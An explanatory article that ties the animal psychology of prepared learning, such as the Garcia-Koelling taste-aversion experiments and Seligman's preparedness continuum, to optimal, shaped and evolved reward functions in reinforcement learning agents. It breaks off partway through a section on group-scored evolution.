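# Evolved and meta-learned reward biases in artificial agents, and their parallel with prepared learning

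## Prepared learning and the parts of a learning agent

Prepared learning is the tendency of a species to learn some associations between a cue and a consequence much faster than others. A cue is anything an animal perceives that may come to predict reward or punishment, such as a taste, a flash of light or a tone of voice. Rats learn to avoid a new flavour after a single bout of sickness, but they learn almost nothing about a light that came before the same sickness. The usual explanation is that this tendency evolved because animals that quickly learned which foods had poisoned them left more offspring.

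Artificial agents, meaning computer programs that learn by trial and error, can also start out with biases. Researchers can choose these by hand, or search over many simulated lifetimes and keep the settings that work best. How closely a bias resembles prepared learning depends on which part of the agent it is built into.

### The bright, noisy, sweet water

The classic demonstration grew out of radiation research. In the 1950s, the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues looked for effects of low doses of radiation on rats. They found hardly any, except that the rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles, but not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. According to Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, the team suspected that the plastic gave the water a faint taste. When they added saccharin to make the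 taste obvious, the rats' drinking fell sharply.

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested this observation with two cues and two punishments. Rats licked a spout that gave saccharin-flavoured water, and their licks also set off a light and a noise, so the taste and the audiovisual cue came together. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others a shock to the feet. After several such pairings, they tested each cue separately. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

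The reversal is hard to explain by how noticeable the cues were or how harsh the punishments were. If rats simply noticed tastes more than lights, both groups would have avoided the taste more. If illness were simply the harsher punishment, the ill rats would have avoided both cues more than the shocked rats did. Domjan adds that people tend to remember the result as a fact about poison, although the design is symmetrical and provides just as much evidence about fear, since rats easily learn to associate shock with lights and noises but learn poorly to associate it with tastes.

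These findings conflicted with the prevailing view that the laws of learning were general, so that an experimenter could pair almost any cue with any consequence and expect the same result. The learning researcher Gregory Kimble wrote in 1956 that responses "can be conditioned to any stimulus that the organism can perceive" (quoted in a Macmillan psychology textbook). Several journals rejected the rat paper. Garcia (1981) recalled with some bitterness that some referees thought it used too many treatments and others too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with the size and taste of food pellets as the two cues, and got the same crossed pattern.

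A better objection was that neither experiment included control rats that had been exposed to the cues without the punishments. Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland pointed out in 1976 that a shock might make a rat jumpy about lights and sounds for a while, and an illness might make it wary of tastes, even if the rat had learned no association. Domjan and his student Van Miller looked for this effect and found it, but it was gone five minutes after a shock and six hours after a lithium injection. They then gave rats a single pairing of one cue with one punishment, and the other punishment a day later, so that every conditioned rat had experienced both before the test. The rats almost completely avoided the light if it had come before shock and the saccharin if it had come before illness. Rats given the other two combinations showed no sign of learning.

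Adult rats might still have learned, over many meals, that tastes go with stomach trouble. Domjan and Gerald Gemberling therefore tested pups one day after birth, replacing the light with the feel of a cardboard surface because pups that young cannot yet see or hear. The pups already showed the crossed pattern. They could conceivably have learned it in the womb, but Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is more plausible, and it is hard to see what a fetus could learn about cardboard and shock. The evidence is good, but by Domjan's count fewer than a dozen papers bear on the full two-by-two comparison, and his own group wrote five of them.

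### Seligman's scale

Martin Seligman generalized these findings in 1970 by proposing a continuum in which organisms are *prepared* to associate some events, *unprepared* for others, and *contraprepared* for others still. *Sobre la generalidad de las leyes del aprendizaje*, the Spanish translation of his paper, lists cases at both ends. Rats are prepared to link taste with illness and contraprepared to link taste with shock. Pigeons will start pecking a lit key even when pecking does not affect whether grain arrives, while cats have trouble learning to lick themselves to escape, and dogs do not learn to yawn for food. Animals can sometimes learn contraprepared associations. Other researchers have since used shock to teach rats to avoid a taste, although, as Domjan notes, under conditions very different from those of the crossed experiments.

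Seligman's interest had a personal source. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Seligman (1980) describes eating sauce béarnaise on a steak in 1966 and vomiting about six hours later. The sauce tasted foul to him for at least the next thirteen years, but the steak and the white plates did not trouble him. Knowing that a stomach flu was going around made no difference. The aversion was odd because it attached to the sauce alone, formed despite the long delay, lasted for years, and was unaffected by what he knew. These features need not have the same cause, and an agent's designer would have to build them in separately.

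### Reward, learned value and prediction error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies agents learning from reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward in total. Because rewards often come late, many agents also keep a *value function*, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state.

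Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, match these parts to animal psychology. The reward in an artificial agent corresponds to *primary reward* in an animal, such as food or pain, which evolution has made good or bad for the animal without any learning. The value function corresponds to secondary reward, here called *learned value*. For example, a rat that has often heard a click just before food comes to value the click itself. Learned value fades if the cue stops predicting primary reward, whereas primary reward doesn't depend on predicting another reward.

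The *prediction error* drives learning. *Rescorla-Wagner rule* (Braun, 2020) defines it as δ = r − v, where r is the reward that arrived and v is the reward the learner expected. If δ is zero, the reward was as expected and there is nothing to learn.

### Why one learning rate per cue is not enough

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built this idea into a rule that they published in 1972. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, trace it to an effect called blocking. Teach an animal that a light predicts shock, then sound a tone along with the light, and the animal learns little about the tone, because the light already predicts the shock. The rule captures this by making all the cues present share one prediction. After each trial, the strength *V* of each cue that was present changes by

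ΔV(cue) = α(cue) × β(consequence) × (λ − sum of V over all cues present).

Here λ is the maximum associative strength that the consequence can support, the bracket is the prediction error, and α and β set the speed of learning. In *rescorlaWagner*, a function for fitting the model in the statistical language R, α depends only on the cue and β only on the consequence, and both stay fixed. The rule is mathematically the same as the "delta rule" for training simple neural networks, as Siegel and Allan note, so what follows applies to artificial learners too.

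Now put the bright, noisy, sweet water through it. Taste and light start at zero and always appear together, so they face the same error on every trial. With the same consequence they also share the same β. The only thing that differs between them is α, and so after any number of trials

V(taste) / V(light) = α(taste) / α(light).

Neither β nor λ appears in this ratio, so making the consequence stronger, or making the animal learn faster about it, changes both associations by the same factor. The rule with one rate per cue therefore cannot produce the crossed result, because α(taste) would have to be larger than α(light) for taste to become the stronger cue for illness, and smaller for light to become the stronger cue for shock.

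A simple fix is to replace the product α × β with a table that holds a separate rate for each pairing of cue and consequence. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Cue | Rate with illness | Rate with shock |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Light and noise | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Suppose illness counts as a reward of −1. On the first trial the rat expects nothing, so the error is −1 − 0 = −1. The value of the taste moves to 0.80 × −1 = −0.80, and that of the light and noise to 0.05 × −1 = −0.05. Together they now predict −0.85, leaving an error of −0.15 on the second trial. That trial moves the taste to −0.92 and the light and noise to about −0.06. Nearly all the learning happens in the first pairing and goes to the taste. If shock replaces illness, the same arithmetic gives −0.80 to the light and noise and −0.05 to the taste after one trial.

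The entries in this table are *associabilities*, the rates at which a given cue gains value when it comes with a given consequence. Textbooks often use the word for α alone, but α depends only on the cue, so it cannot account for the experiment's result. Seligman's scale roughly corresponds to these rates, with prepared pairs near the top of the range and contraprepared pairs close to zero.

### Four places for a built-in bias

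The table is one of at least four places where a designer, or evolution, could put a bias in an agent of this kind. *Reward prior* is a convenient name for a bias in any of them.

The most direct is the primary reward function. A designer who wants an agent to avoid sweet water can make sweetness itself worth −1. The agent then dislikes its first sip and goes on disliking it, however many harmless sips follow. Much of what people call instinct looks like this from outside. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, describe fruit flies that, with no relevant experience, prefer to lay their eggs on fruit containing limonene, a choice that helps protect the eggs from parasitic wasps. Singh and colleagues make a similar case for curiosity. Rats will cross an electrified grid to explore a new space, and exploring keeps its pull without ever being paired again with food or safety,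 which is how a primary reward behaves and a learned one does not. (They call the reward function that gives a particular agent the highest expected fitness its optimal reward function.)

A bias can also be built into the agent's initial value estimates. Here sweetness itself carries no penalty, but the agent starts out expecting one, with V(taste) at, say, −0.5 instead of zero. This agent and the previous one may act alike on the first sip. Their behavior diverges later because harmless sips gradually correct a wrong expectation but don't change a primary dislike.

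Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a head start of this sort makes a taste's value change less after an illness, even though the animal can appear to learn faster. At a learning rate of 0.5, one bout of illness takes a taste's value from 0 to −0.5, but takes a value that started at −0.5 only to −0.75, half as large a change. An observer, however, sees behaviour and not values. If animals refuse the drink only when its value is below −0.6, one with the head start will refuse after a single illness and one without it will need two, so the first will look like the quicker learner. The dispute over human phobias is somewhat similar. *Preparedness and phobias* (Davey, 2010), which first appeared in 1995, contrasts specific evolved associations with an expectancy bias, in which people already expect something bad to follow snakes and spiders. It is easier to tell a head start from faster learning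 in an artificial agent, at least when a researcher can read its stored values.

The third place for a bias is the associability table, and a bias here is prepared learning in the strict sense. Before any pairing, the agent has no preference for or against the cue, but how readily it learns one depends on the consequence that follows. Versace and Vallortigara make much the same distinction in animals, between unlearned preferences for particular stimuli and predispositions to learn particular associations faster. Selection can evidently act on these predispositions, since they also report experiments in which dozens of generations of breeding changed what fruit flies learn.

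A standard reinforcement learning agent, however, cannot represent the full table because it receives reward as one number. Illness and shock both reach it as −1, so their two columns merge into one. Such an agent can at most have separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes. It could still be biased so that, for example, a smile gains positive value quickly and negative value slowly. But to reproduce the rats' pattern, an agent must distinguish one kind of bad outcome from another.

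Finally, the bias can lie in the learning rule as a whole. Several features of the béarnaise story belong here, because no entry in a table of rates could produce them. The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not represent time, so it does not explain how a cue can be joined to an illness six hours later. It also has trouble with persistence. With the same high rate in both directions, one harmless meal would take the taste in the worked example from −0.80 back to −0.16, so a lasting aversion needs a rule that unlearns more slowly than it learns. Seligman speculated that the laws of learning might vary with preparedness. The rat pups suggest that the table of rates and the tolerance for delay are separable, and that the table develops first: at one day old they linked taste with illness and texture with shock, but the taste aversion appeared only when the lithium came immediately, not 30 or 90 minutes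 later.

A learning rule found by search may contain something like an associability table, which would make it prepared learning in the strict sense too. Fast learning alone does not show that it has one. One can test for it as in the rat experiment, by training the agent on both cues with each consequence, starting from equal values, and checking whether the cue it learns faster switches when the consequence changes. Biases in the primary reward function and in the starting values are looser analogues. They change what an agent finds rewarding or expects at the outset and can be very useful, but they do not change the relative speeds at which it links different cues to a given consequence.

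## Why the best reward for an agent is not its designer's goal

The primary reward function, one of the four places for a built-in bias, can work better when it rewards more than the designer's goal. Singh and colleagues had a computer search for the reward functions that made agents eat the most food. The best ones also rewarded opening boxes, penalized thirst, and rewarded the agent for doing things it had not done lately. A designer who wants a robot to collect food would more obviously reward it just for collecting food. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning recommends much the same, saying that the reward should specify what the robot is to achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues, one of whom is Barto, still think this is good advice for anyone writing a reward function by hand.

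### Scoring a reward function by the lives it leads to

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated two things that reinforcement learning usually treats as one: the reward an agent learns from, and the score that someone else would give its life as a whole. They call the rule for the score a *fitness function*. For an animal, fitness would be something like the number of its surviving offspring. For a robot, it is whatever the designer cares about. Their set-up has these parts:

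- *A*, the agent, including its learning algorithm and all its settings except the reward function
- *R*, the set of reward functions the agent could have
- *P*, a probability distribution over the environments *M* in which it might live
- *h*, the history of one lifetime, meaning everything the agent observed and did
- *F*, the fitness function, which turns a history into a number

In these terms, the optimal reward function is the member of *R* with the highest expected fitness:

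r* = argmax over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩.

The last term stands for agent *A*'s lifetime in environment *M* when it learns from reward function *r*. The average is over both the random choice of environment and the chance events within each lifetime.

To estimate it, a program picks a candidate reward function, draws an environment, and lets an agent with no experience learn there for one lifetime. It records the agent's fitness, repeats this many times, and moves on to the next candidate. Within each lifetime, the agent learns from reward in the *inner loop*. The *outer loop* searches across lifetimes and compares candidates by fitness, so the agent never needs to observe its own fitness.

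One of the candidates is the fitness-based reward function, which rewards the agent exactly when its fitness rises. Since r* is the best member of *R*, an agent that learns from r* cannot have lower expected fitness than the same agent learning from fitness directly. The only condition, as Sorg (2011) notes in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, is that *R* must include the designer's own reward function. This result follows from the definition of r* alone and does not establish whether any other candidate does better than the fitness-based one. It applies to average fitness, so r* may do worse in some environments, and an approximate search can fail to find it.

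### Thirst, and boxes worth opening

In the first experiment of the 2009 paper, the agent lived on a six-by-six grid that walls divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for each step it was not hungry, and eating kept it from being hungry for one step. Drinking earned no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After drinking, it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

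The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, which could depend only on hunger and thirst. Every one that beat the best fitness-based reward function penalized thirst. The best penalty was small, an extra 0.04 per step for a hungry agent. If being free of thirst was too rewarding, the agent did not eat often enough. In principle, an agent that gets reward only from food can learn to value water as a step toward food. An agent with the penalty built in does not have to learn this.

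The boxes experiment uses the same kind of grid, with a box in each of two randomly chosen corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, then opens fully and the food escapes, so the agent has to eat at once. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of meals in a lifetime. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions that could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, but not on where the agent was.

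They ran two versions. In one, boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The search found these rewards:

| Agent and boxes | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one open and one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
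| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

When food is available throughout its life, a hungry agent receives a clear bonus for getting a box half-open. When food appears only in the second half, the reward for a half-open box is −0.01, but the agent otherwise receives −0.05 on every hungry step, so during the foodless half opening a box is worth 0.04 more than anything else it can do. The agent therefore spends that half learning where the boxes are and how to get to them, and it starts eating at nearly its full rate when food appears. An agent with the best fitness-based reward function receives −0.01 on each of its first 10,000 steps, whatever it does, and only then begins to learn that boxes are useful.

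The small negative rewards also encourage the agent to explore. These agents use *Q-learning*, a method that stores an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward from taking each action in each state. Future rewards are discounted by a factor γ of 0.99 per step, so a reward of −0.05 on every step adds up to −0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = −5. Since the estimates start close to zero, an action the agent has never tried looks better than those it has tried often, so the agent tries it. The best fitness-based reward functions have this effect too, because they give −0.005 or −0.01 for hunger. They did worse than the reward function found by the full search, but much better than a simpler version that gives zero for hunger, presumably because that version lacks this push to explore.

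The top two rows of the table also show that a meal earns more reward if the other box is still open, which is usually the case when the agent has just come from there. The agent with this reward learned to run back and forth between the boxes, while agents with fitness-based rewards mostly stayed by one box and waited for it to close. The experimenters chose the closing probability to make running the better strategy. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the trip takes fewer. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

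Psychologists would call the box-opening *intrinsically motivated* because the agent does it for its own sake. *Intrinsic reward* is primary reward for behaviour that serves fitness only indirectly. Singh and colleagues think it differs from ordinary reward only in degree, since even eating and sex merely make descendants more likely.

### One worm in ten thousand steps

The agent in the boxes experiment could in principle have learned everything it needed to know, given a long enough life, but the agent in the foraging experiment could not. This agent is a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors, with a worm at the far end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when standing on it, and it does not remember which corridors it has checked.

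This agent is a planner. It counts what has followed each action in each situation, builds a model of the world from these counts, and at every step works out the best course of action according to the model. Its reward function has two terms:

r(s, a) = β₁ × (1 if just fed, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took action *a* in state *s*. The second term pays more for actions the bird has not taken recently. Fitness-based reward is the special case β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0. Averaged over 200 lives of 10,000 steps each, the results were:

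| Reward function | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird that learned from worms alone did far worse than one that wandered at random, because its model assumes that whatever the bird can currently observe is all there is to know. Once the bird has found a worm at the end of a corridor, the model predicts that worms turn up there, but the next worm is always somewhere else and stays there until the bird eats it. The model also assumes that an action the bird has never tried will change nothing, so it gives the bird no reason to look in unexplored places. Even a small predicted chance of food in the old corridor then outweighs no predicted chance anywhere else, and the bird typically eats one worm and spends the rest of its life in the wrong place.

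The best reward function leaves the model's false predictions in place, but its reward for neglected actions outweighs them, so the bird visits the corridors one after another. The bird has to keep exploring for its whole life, whereas most uses of reinforcement learning treat exploration as a temporary phase.

A better reward function can partly make up for the missing memory. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same problem for 200,000 steps and added an agent that tracks which corridors it has checked and plans accordingly. That agent ate 0.115 worms per step. With the best reward function, the bird without this memory ate 0.075 per step, about 65% as many. With fitness-based reward, it ate fewer than two worms in the whole run.

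The experiments show that a reward function that departs from fitness can be much better than fitness itself, but not that a search would arrive at the idea of curiosity unaided. The researchers chose the two terms of the reward function because they expected a bonus for neglected actions to help, so the search only had to find the weights. The boxes search had more freedom, but the experimenters had still decided that the reward could depend on boxes and not on location. Trying every candidate is also too slow for large problems. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaced this exhaustive search with small adjustments to the reward while the agent is running.

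### The agent's limits decide how much there is to gain

Sorg, Singh and Lewis propose that, in general, a reward that differs from the designer's goal helps because the agent is limited, and that which reward helps depends on the limit. They conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a different reward, since it would already find the best possible behaviour when rewarded for the designer's goal.

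They tested this by varying one limit at a time. In the corridor world, they let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that plans zero steps ahead moves at random whatever its reward, and one that plans eight steps ahead can always find its way to the worm. The best reward function brought no benefit at these two extremes but helped a great deal in between. Sometimes a bird with the best reward did at least as well as one that had the designer's reward and could plan two steps further ahead.

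An agent with a poor model of its world can do better with a reward that differs from its designer's goal. In the Dark Room world, the room in the middle of the grid has two squares that look identical to the agent. With the designer's reward, the agent kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The search for a better reward function included a term for how wrong the model had recently been in each place, and the best function heavily penalized such errors. With that function, the agent took the long way around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138. The best agent that avoids the room eats 0.0903. A similar penalty worked in a second world, where a fan blew the agent off course, and the reward function found for each world also did well in the other.

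The researchers built these worlds, mostly to expose a particular weakness, but their last experiment used a standard problem in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. The designer wants the arm to do this in as few steps as possible. The best reward function they found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1, and it sped up learning in every version of the agent except the crudest.

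A short lifetime also limits what an agent can learn. Sorg showed this with an agent that could eat worms from one corner of a grid or use them as bait to catch fish in another. The designer valued a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. Eating worms is easy to learn, but catching a fish requires carrying a worm across the grid without eating it, which took the agent about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg searched for the best reward function separately for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

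For lives of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function strongly rewarded worms and strongly penalized fish. The agent had time to learn to fish, but not to make up for the time spent learning. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward function strongly rewarded fish and strongly penalized worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait. An agent whose rewards kept the designer's order of preference did best by fishing only when its life lasted about 40,000 steps or more. The designer preferred fish to worms throughout, so the sign of a built-in reward depends on what the agent has time to learn and is a poor guide to what the designer values.

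The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, had reached a similar conclusion about people. They asked why evolution gave us a taste for food and sex, and not just a desire for descendants together with the wits to work out what leads to them. In their model, an agent chooses whether to take an option, such as eating something. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability *p*, and if it refuses, with probability *q*. It does not know these probabilities, but forms an estimate δ of the difference *p* − *q*. Survival is worth 1 to it and the act of eating is worth *y*, so it eats when y + δ > 0. The value of *y* that gives the best chance of survival satisfies

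𝔼[p − q | δ = −y] = 0.

When the agent is exactly undecided, the true odds should be even. If its estimates are right at the point where δ = 0, the best *y* is zero and a taste for eating serves no purpose. If it underestimates the benefit of eating at that point, a positive *y* corrects the mistake.

One of their examples shows the size of the effect. Let *p* be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and let the agent observe it exactly. Let *q* always be 1/3, but let the agent's impression of it be a random number between 0 and 1. The agent refuses food too often because, on average, it overestimates how safe refusing is. When it estimates *p* − *q* as δ, the expected value of *p* − *q* is 1/6 + δ/2. This is zero at δ = −1/3, so the best *y* is 1/3. This taste for eating raises the agent's survival rate from 50% to about 52.5%, a bit less than half the way to the 55.6% achieved by an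 agent that knows *q*.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution adjusts an agent's tastes instead of improving its beliefs because tastes are easier to adjust. Selection can slightly raise or lower animals' liking for carrots and keep whatever works, without any animal having to understand vitamin A. They also cite a reason from the economist Arthur Robson that is closer to the boxes experiment. An animal has too few descendants to use them as feedback on which foods are good, but it has many meals to learn from.

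Their model implies that built-in rewards reflect the agent's mistakes more than the importance of the act. Even a very important act needs no reward of its own if the agent already knows what it leads to and values that outcome. This fits the foraging bird, whose best reward function weighted neglected actions nearly seven times as heavily as food.

### Why a temporary nudge is not enough

Designers who add extra rewards usually intend them to help the agent learn, not to change its goal. This technique, called *reward shaping*, can go wrong. Sorg describes an agent that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. When they rewarded it for moving toward the destination without penalizing it for moving away, it rode in circles.

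Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher closer to the goal. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is then

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a path of *n* steps, the middle terms cancel, and the discounted extra rewards add up to γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start). Riding in a circle therefore earns nothing. Over an endless life, the first term shrinks to zero, so the total depends only on where the agent started, and the best policy stays the same. Ng and his co-authors also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

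Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003, showed that this kind of shaping is the same thing as a set of starting values. Take two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping rewards, and the other does not, but has Φ(s) added to its starting Q-values in every state. After the same experience, the prediction error of the first is

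r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

The second agent's values are Q + Φ, so its error is

r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

which is the same expression in a different order. Both agents therefore change their values by the same amount at every step. They also behave alike, because Φ(s) raises all the actions in a state equally and the usual ways of choosing an action depend only on the differences between them.

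Potential-based shaping thus belongs with the built-in expectations of the previous section, although it looks like a change to the reward function. Experience gradually corrects it, which limits what it can do. In the boxes world, a shaping reward for opening boxes would have had to keep its effect through 10,000 steps without food. In the corridor world, shaping could not have helped the bird at all, because the bird already follows the best policy according to its mistaken model, and shaping is guaranteed to leave that policy unchanged.

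Game-playing programs commonly look some moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, found a similar limit on this method. For many agents that plan this way, a suitable reward function can reproduce the effect of any such estimate, but some reward functions have effects that no estimate can reproduce. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of running in a humanoid robot, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on extra rewards that can change the best policy. Engineers who use such rewards have to watch for loopholes like the one in the bicycle example.

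### How close this comes to preparedness

The outer loop selects a reward function suited to what stays the same across environments, and the inner loop learns what varies. Evolution and learning seem to divide the work in much the same way. In the boxes world, every environment had two boxes and the same rules about food, and the best reward function made use of those facts. The location of the boxes changed from one life to the next, so each agent had to learn it. Wherever a rat lives, illness tends to come from something it swallowed, but which food is poisonous varies from place to place. A bias that links taste with illness builds in the connection between food and illness, and the rat learns from experience which foods are poisonous.

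Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that a danger should be left to experience when people who survive it get a warning. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise nothing happens, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise causes illness. The mushroom is more dangerous on any one occasion. But someone who gets ill from it can stop eating it, whereas someone who crosses the swamp safely has received no warning. At these odds, a person who crosses every day for a year has about a 31% chance of dying. A built-in fear is therefore more useful for snakes, and people can learn about mushrooms by eating them. Poisoned food is like the mushroom for rats, since a dose that only sickens a rat gives it a chance to learn. The numbers are invented and the argument is about what would be useful, so it is not evidence that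 human fear of snakes evolved this way.

On the strict definition, however, none of these searches produced prepared learning. Singh and colleagues tried several learning rates for each reward function in the boxes world and used the best one, but each agent had a single rate for all its states, actions and rewards. A cue therefore couldn't gain value faster with one consequence than with another, as taste did with illness in Garcia and Koelling's rats. The search instead changed how rewarding a half-open box was in itself. The agent kept opening boxes for 10,000 steps although no food had ever followed.

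The agent begins eating almost as soon as the food arrives, but only because it had already learned to reach and open the boxes for a different reward. This can be mistaken for fast learning, as can a head start from the agent's starting values.

The same distinction would apply to a smile. Barto, Singh and Lewis observe in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that some reward signals may come from other agents who can see only the learner's outward behaviour. A teacher is in that position. A search over reward functions could make smiles rewarding from the start if they meant approval in every environment, but it could not make an agent quick to learn what a smile means if the meaning varied.

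That restriction comes from what the researchers chose to vary, not from the formula. Sorg, Singh and Lewis define the best limited agent as the result of searching over its reward function and its other settings together. A table of associabilities could be one of those settings, if the agent could tell the consequences apart. The outer loop would then score each table by the fitness of the agents that used it, and could produce prepared learning in the strict sense.

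## How reward functions are evolved

Singh and colleagues could test every candidate reward function because they never had more than 54,000. A reward function with fifteen weights, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁵ versions. An evolutionary search tests a few at a time and builds on those that did best. It may never find the optimal reward function, but it can improve on its starting point with the computing power available to a laboratory.

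Most such searches repeat the same steps:

1. A genome, usually a list of numbers, specifies a reward function.
2. An agent learns from it for one lifetime and receives a fitness score, as in the exhaustive search.
3. The genomes with the best scores become parents, and the program discards the rest.
4. Each child gets a copy of its parent's genome with small random changes, and the loop starts again.

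A child agent normally inherits its parent's reward function but nothing the parent learned from it. The reward functions that evolve depend heavily on what the genome can encode and on what determines which agents reproduce.

### Fifteen numbers and a lucky seed

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this loop to ask whether an agent's motives should change as it grows up. Human newborns first discover that they can make things happen, older infants prefer what is new, and adolescents respond unusually strongly to reward. The study turns each stage into an intrinsic reward. *Agency* pays 1 whenever the agent's action changes its position, its direction or what it is carrying. *Novelty* pays 1/√N for a state the agent has visited N times. *Reactivity* pays more the closer the agent is to its goal.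 The total reward at time *t* is

r(t) = task reward + 0.003 × [a(t) × agency + n(t) × novelty + c(t) × reactivity].

The genome sets each of the three weights at five moments in training, with straight lines in between, which makes fifteen numbers. A generation had twelve genomes and a search ran for fifteen generations, so each search needed up to 180 complete training runs. The fitness function counted only the task reward. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba ran the search with four standard evolutionary algorithms, which differ in how they choose and alter parents, on two small grid puzzles about finding a key and getting through a locked door. These are the average scores when ten new agents learned with each reward:

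| Reward | DoorKey puzzle | KeyCorridor puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Evolved by L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Evolved by DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved by CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved by xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Hand-made, human order | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-made, reverse order | 0 | 0.628 |
| Hand-made, equal weights | 0 | 0 |

Every evolved schedule started with novelty as the largest weight, whereas the human order starts with agency. The hand-made schedule in the human order failed completely. Equal weights failed just as badly, so the order was not the only problem, and the result is weak evidence about human development. The task reward worked well alone, so the added rewards did harm. One likely reason is that the agent receives the reactivity reward at every step it is near the goal, so it can collect the reward by standing there. Potential-based shaping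 would reward only progress. An evolved genome could avoid this problem by making the extra weights tiny. On KeyCorridor, the two algorithms that gave the extra rewards less weight did much better than the two that gave them more.

Luck can also affect measured fitness. Each genome's fitness came from a single training run, always with the same random seed. On KeyCorridor, two of the winning schedules then scored zero with seven of the ten seeds. The best score on that puzzle had appeared in the first generation, and fourteen more generations of selection and mutation did not improve on it. The search did make progress on DoorKey, but the best schedule's lead over the task reward is only about one and a half standard errors, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did not test it for significance.

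### From networks to programs

The idea of evolving what an agent learns from goes back to 1991. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, put simulated creatures on a 100-by-100 grid with plants to eat, trees for shelter, walls and carnivores. Each creature's genome set the initial weights of two small neural networks. The evaluation network used what the creature sensed to compute a number for how good its situation was, and its weights stayed fixed for life. The action network chose the creature's moves, and its weights changed with learning. If the evaluation rose after a move, the creature became more likely to repeat that move in similar situations. If it fell, the creature became less likely to do so. The evaluation network is in effect a built-in reward function, while the inherited weights of the action network are inborn habits that learning can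 overwrite.

A neural network can represent many reward functions, but its weights are hard to interpret. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used *genetic programming*, a method he developed further with Andrew Barto and Lee Spector. The genome is a small computer program that calculates the reward, and the search alters pieces of it. The researcher still chooses the program's possible inputs, but does not have to decide beforehand how to combine them.

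### Scoring the group

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, changed whose success counts. Five agents played one of two apple-collecting games in which selfish agents do badly. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean up waste, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so if the group picks them all, no more grow.

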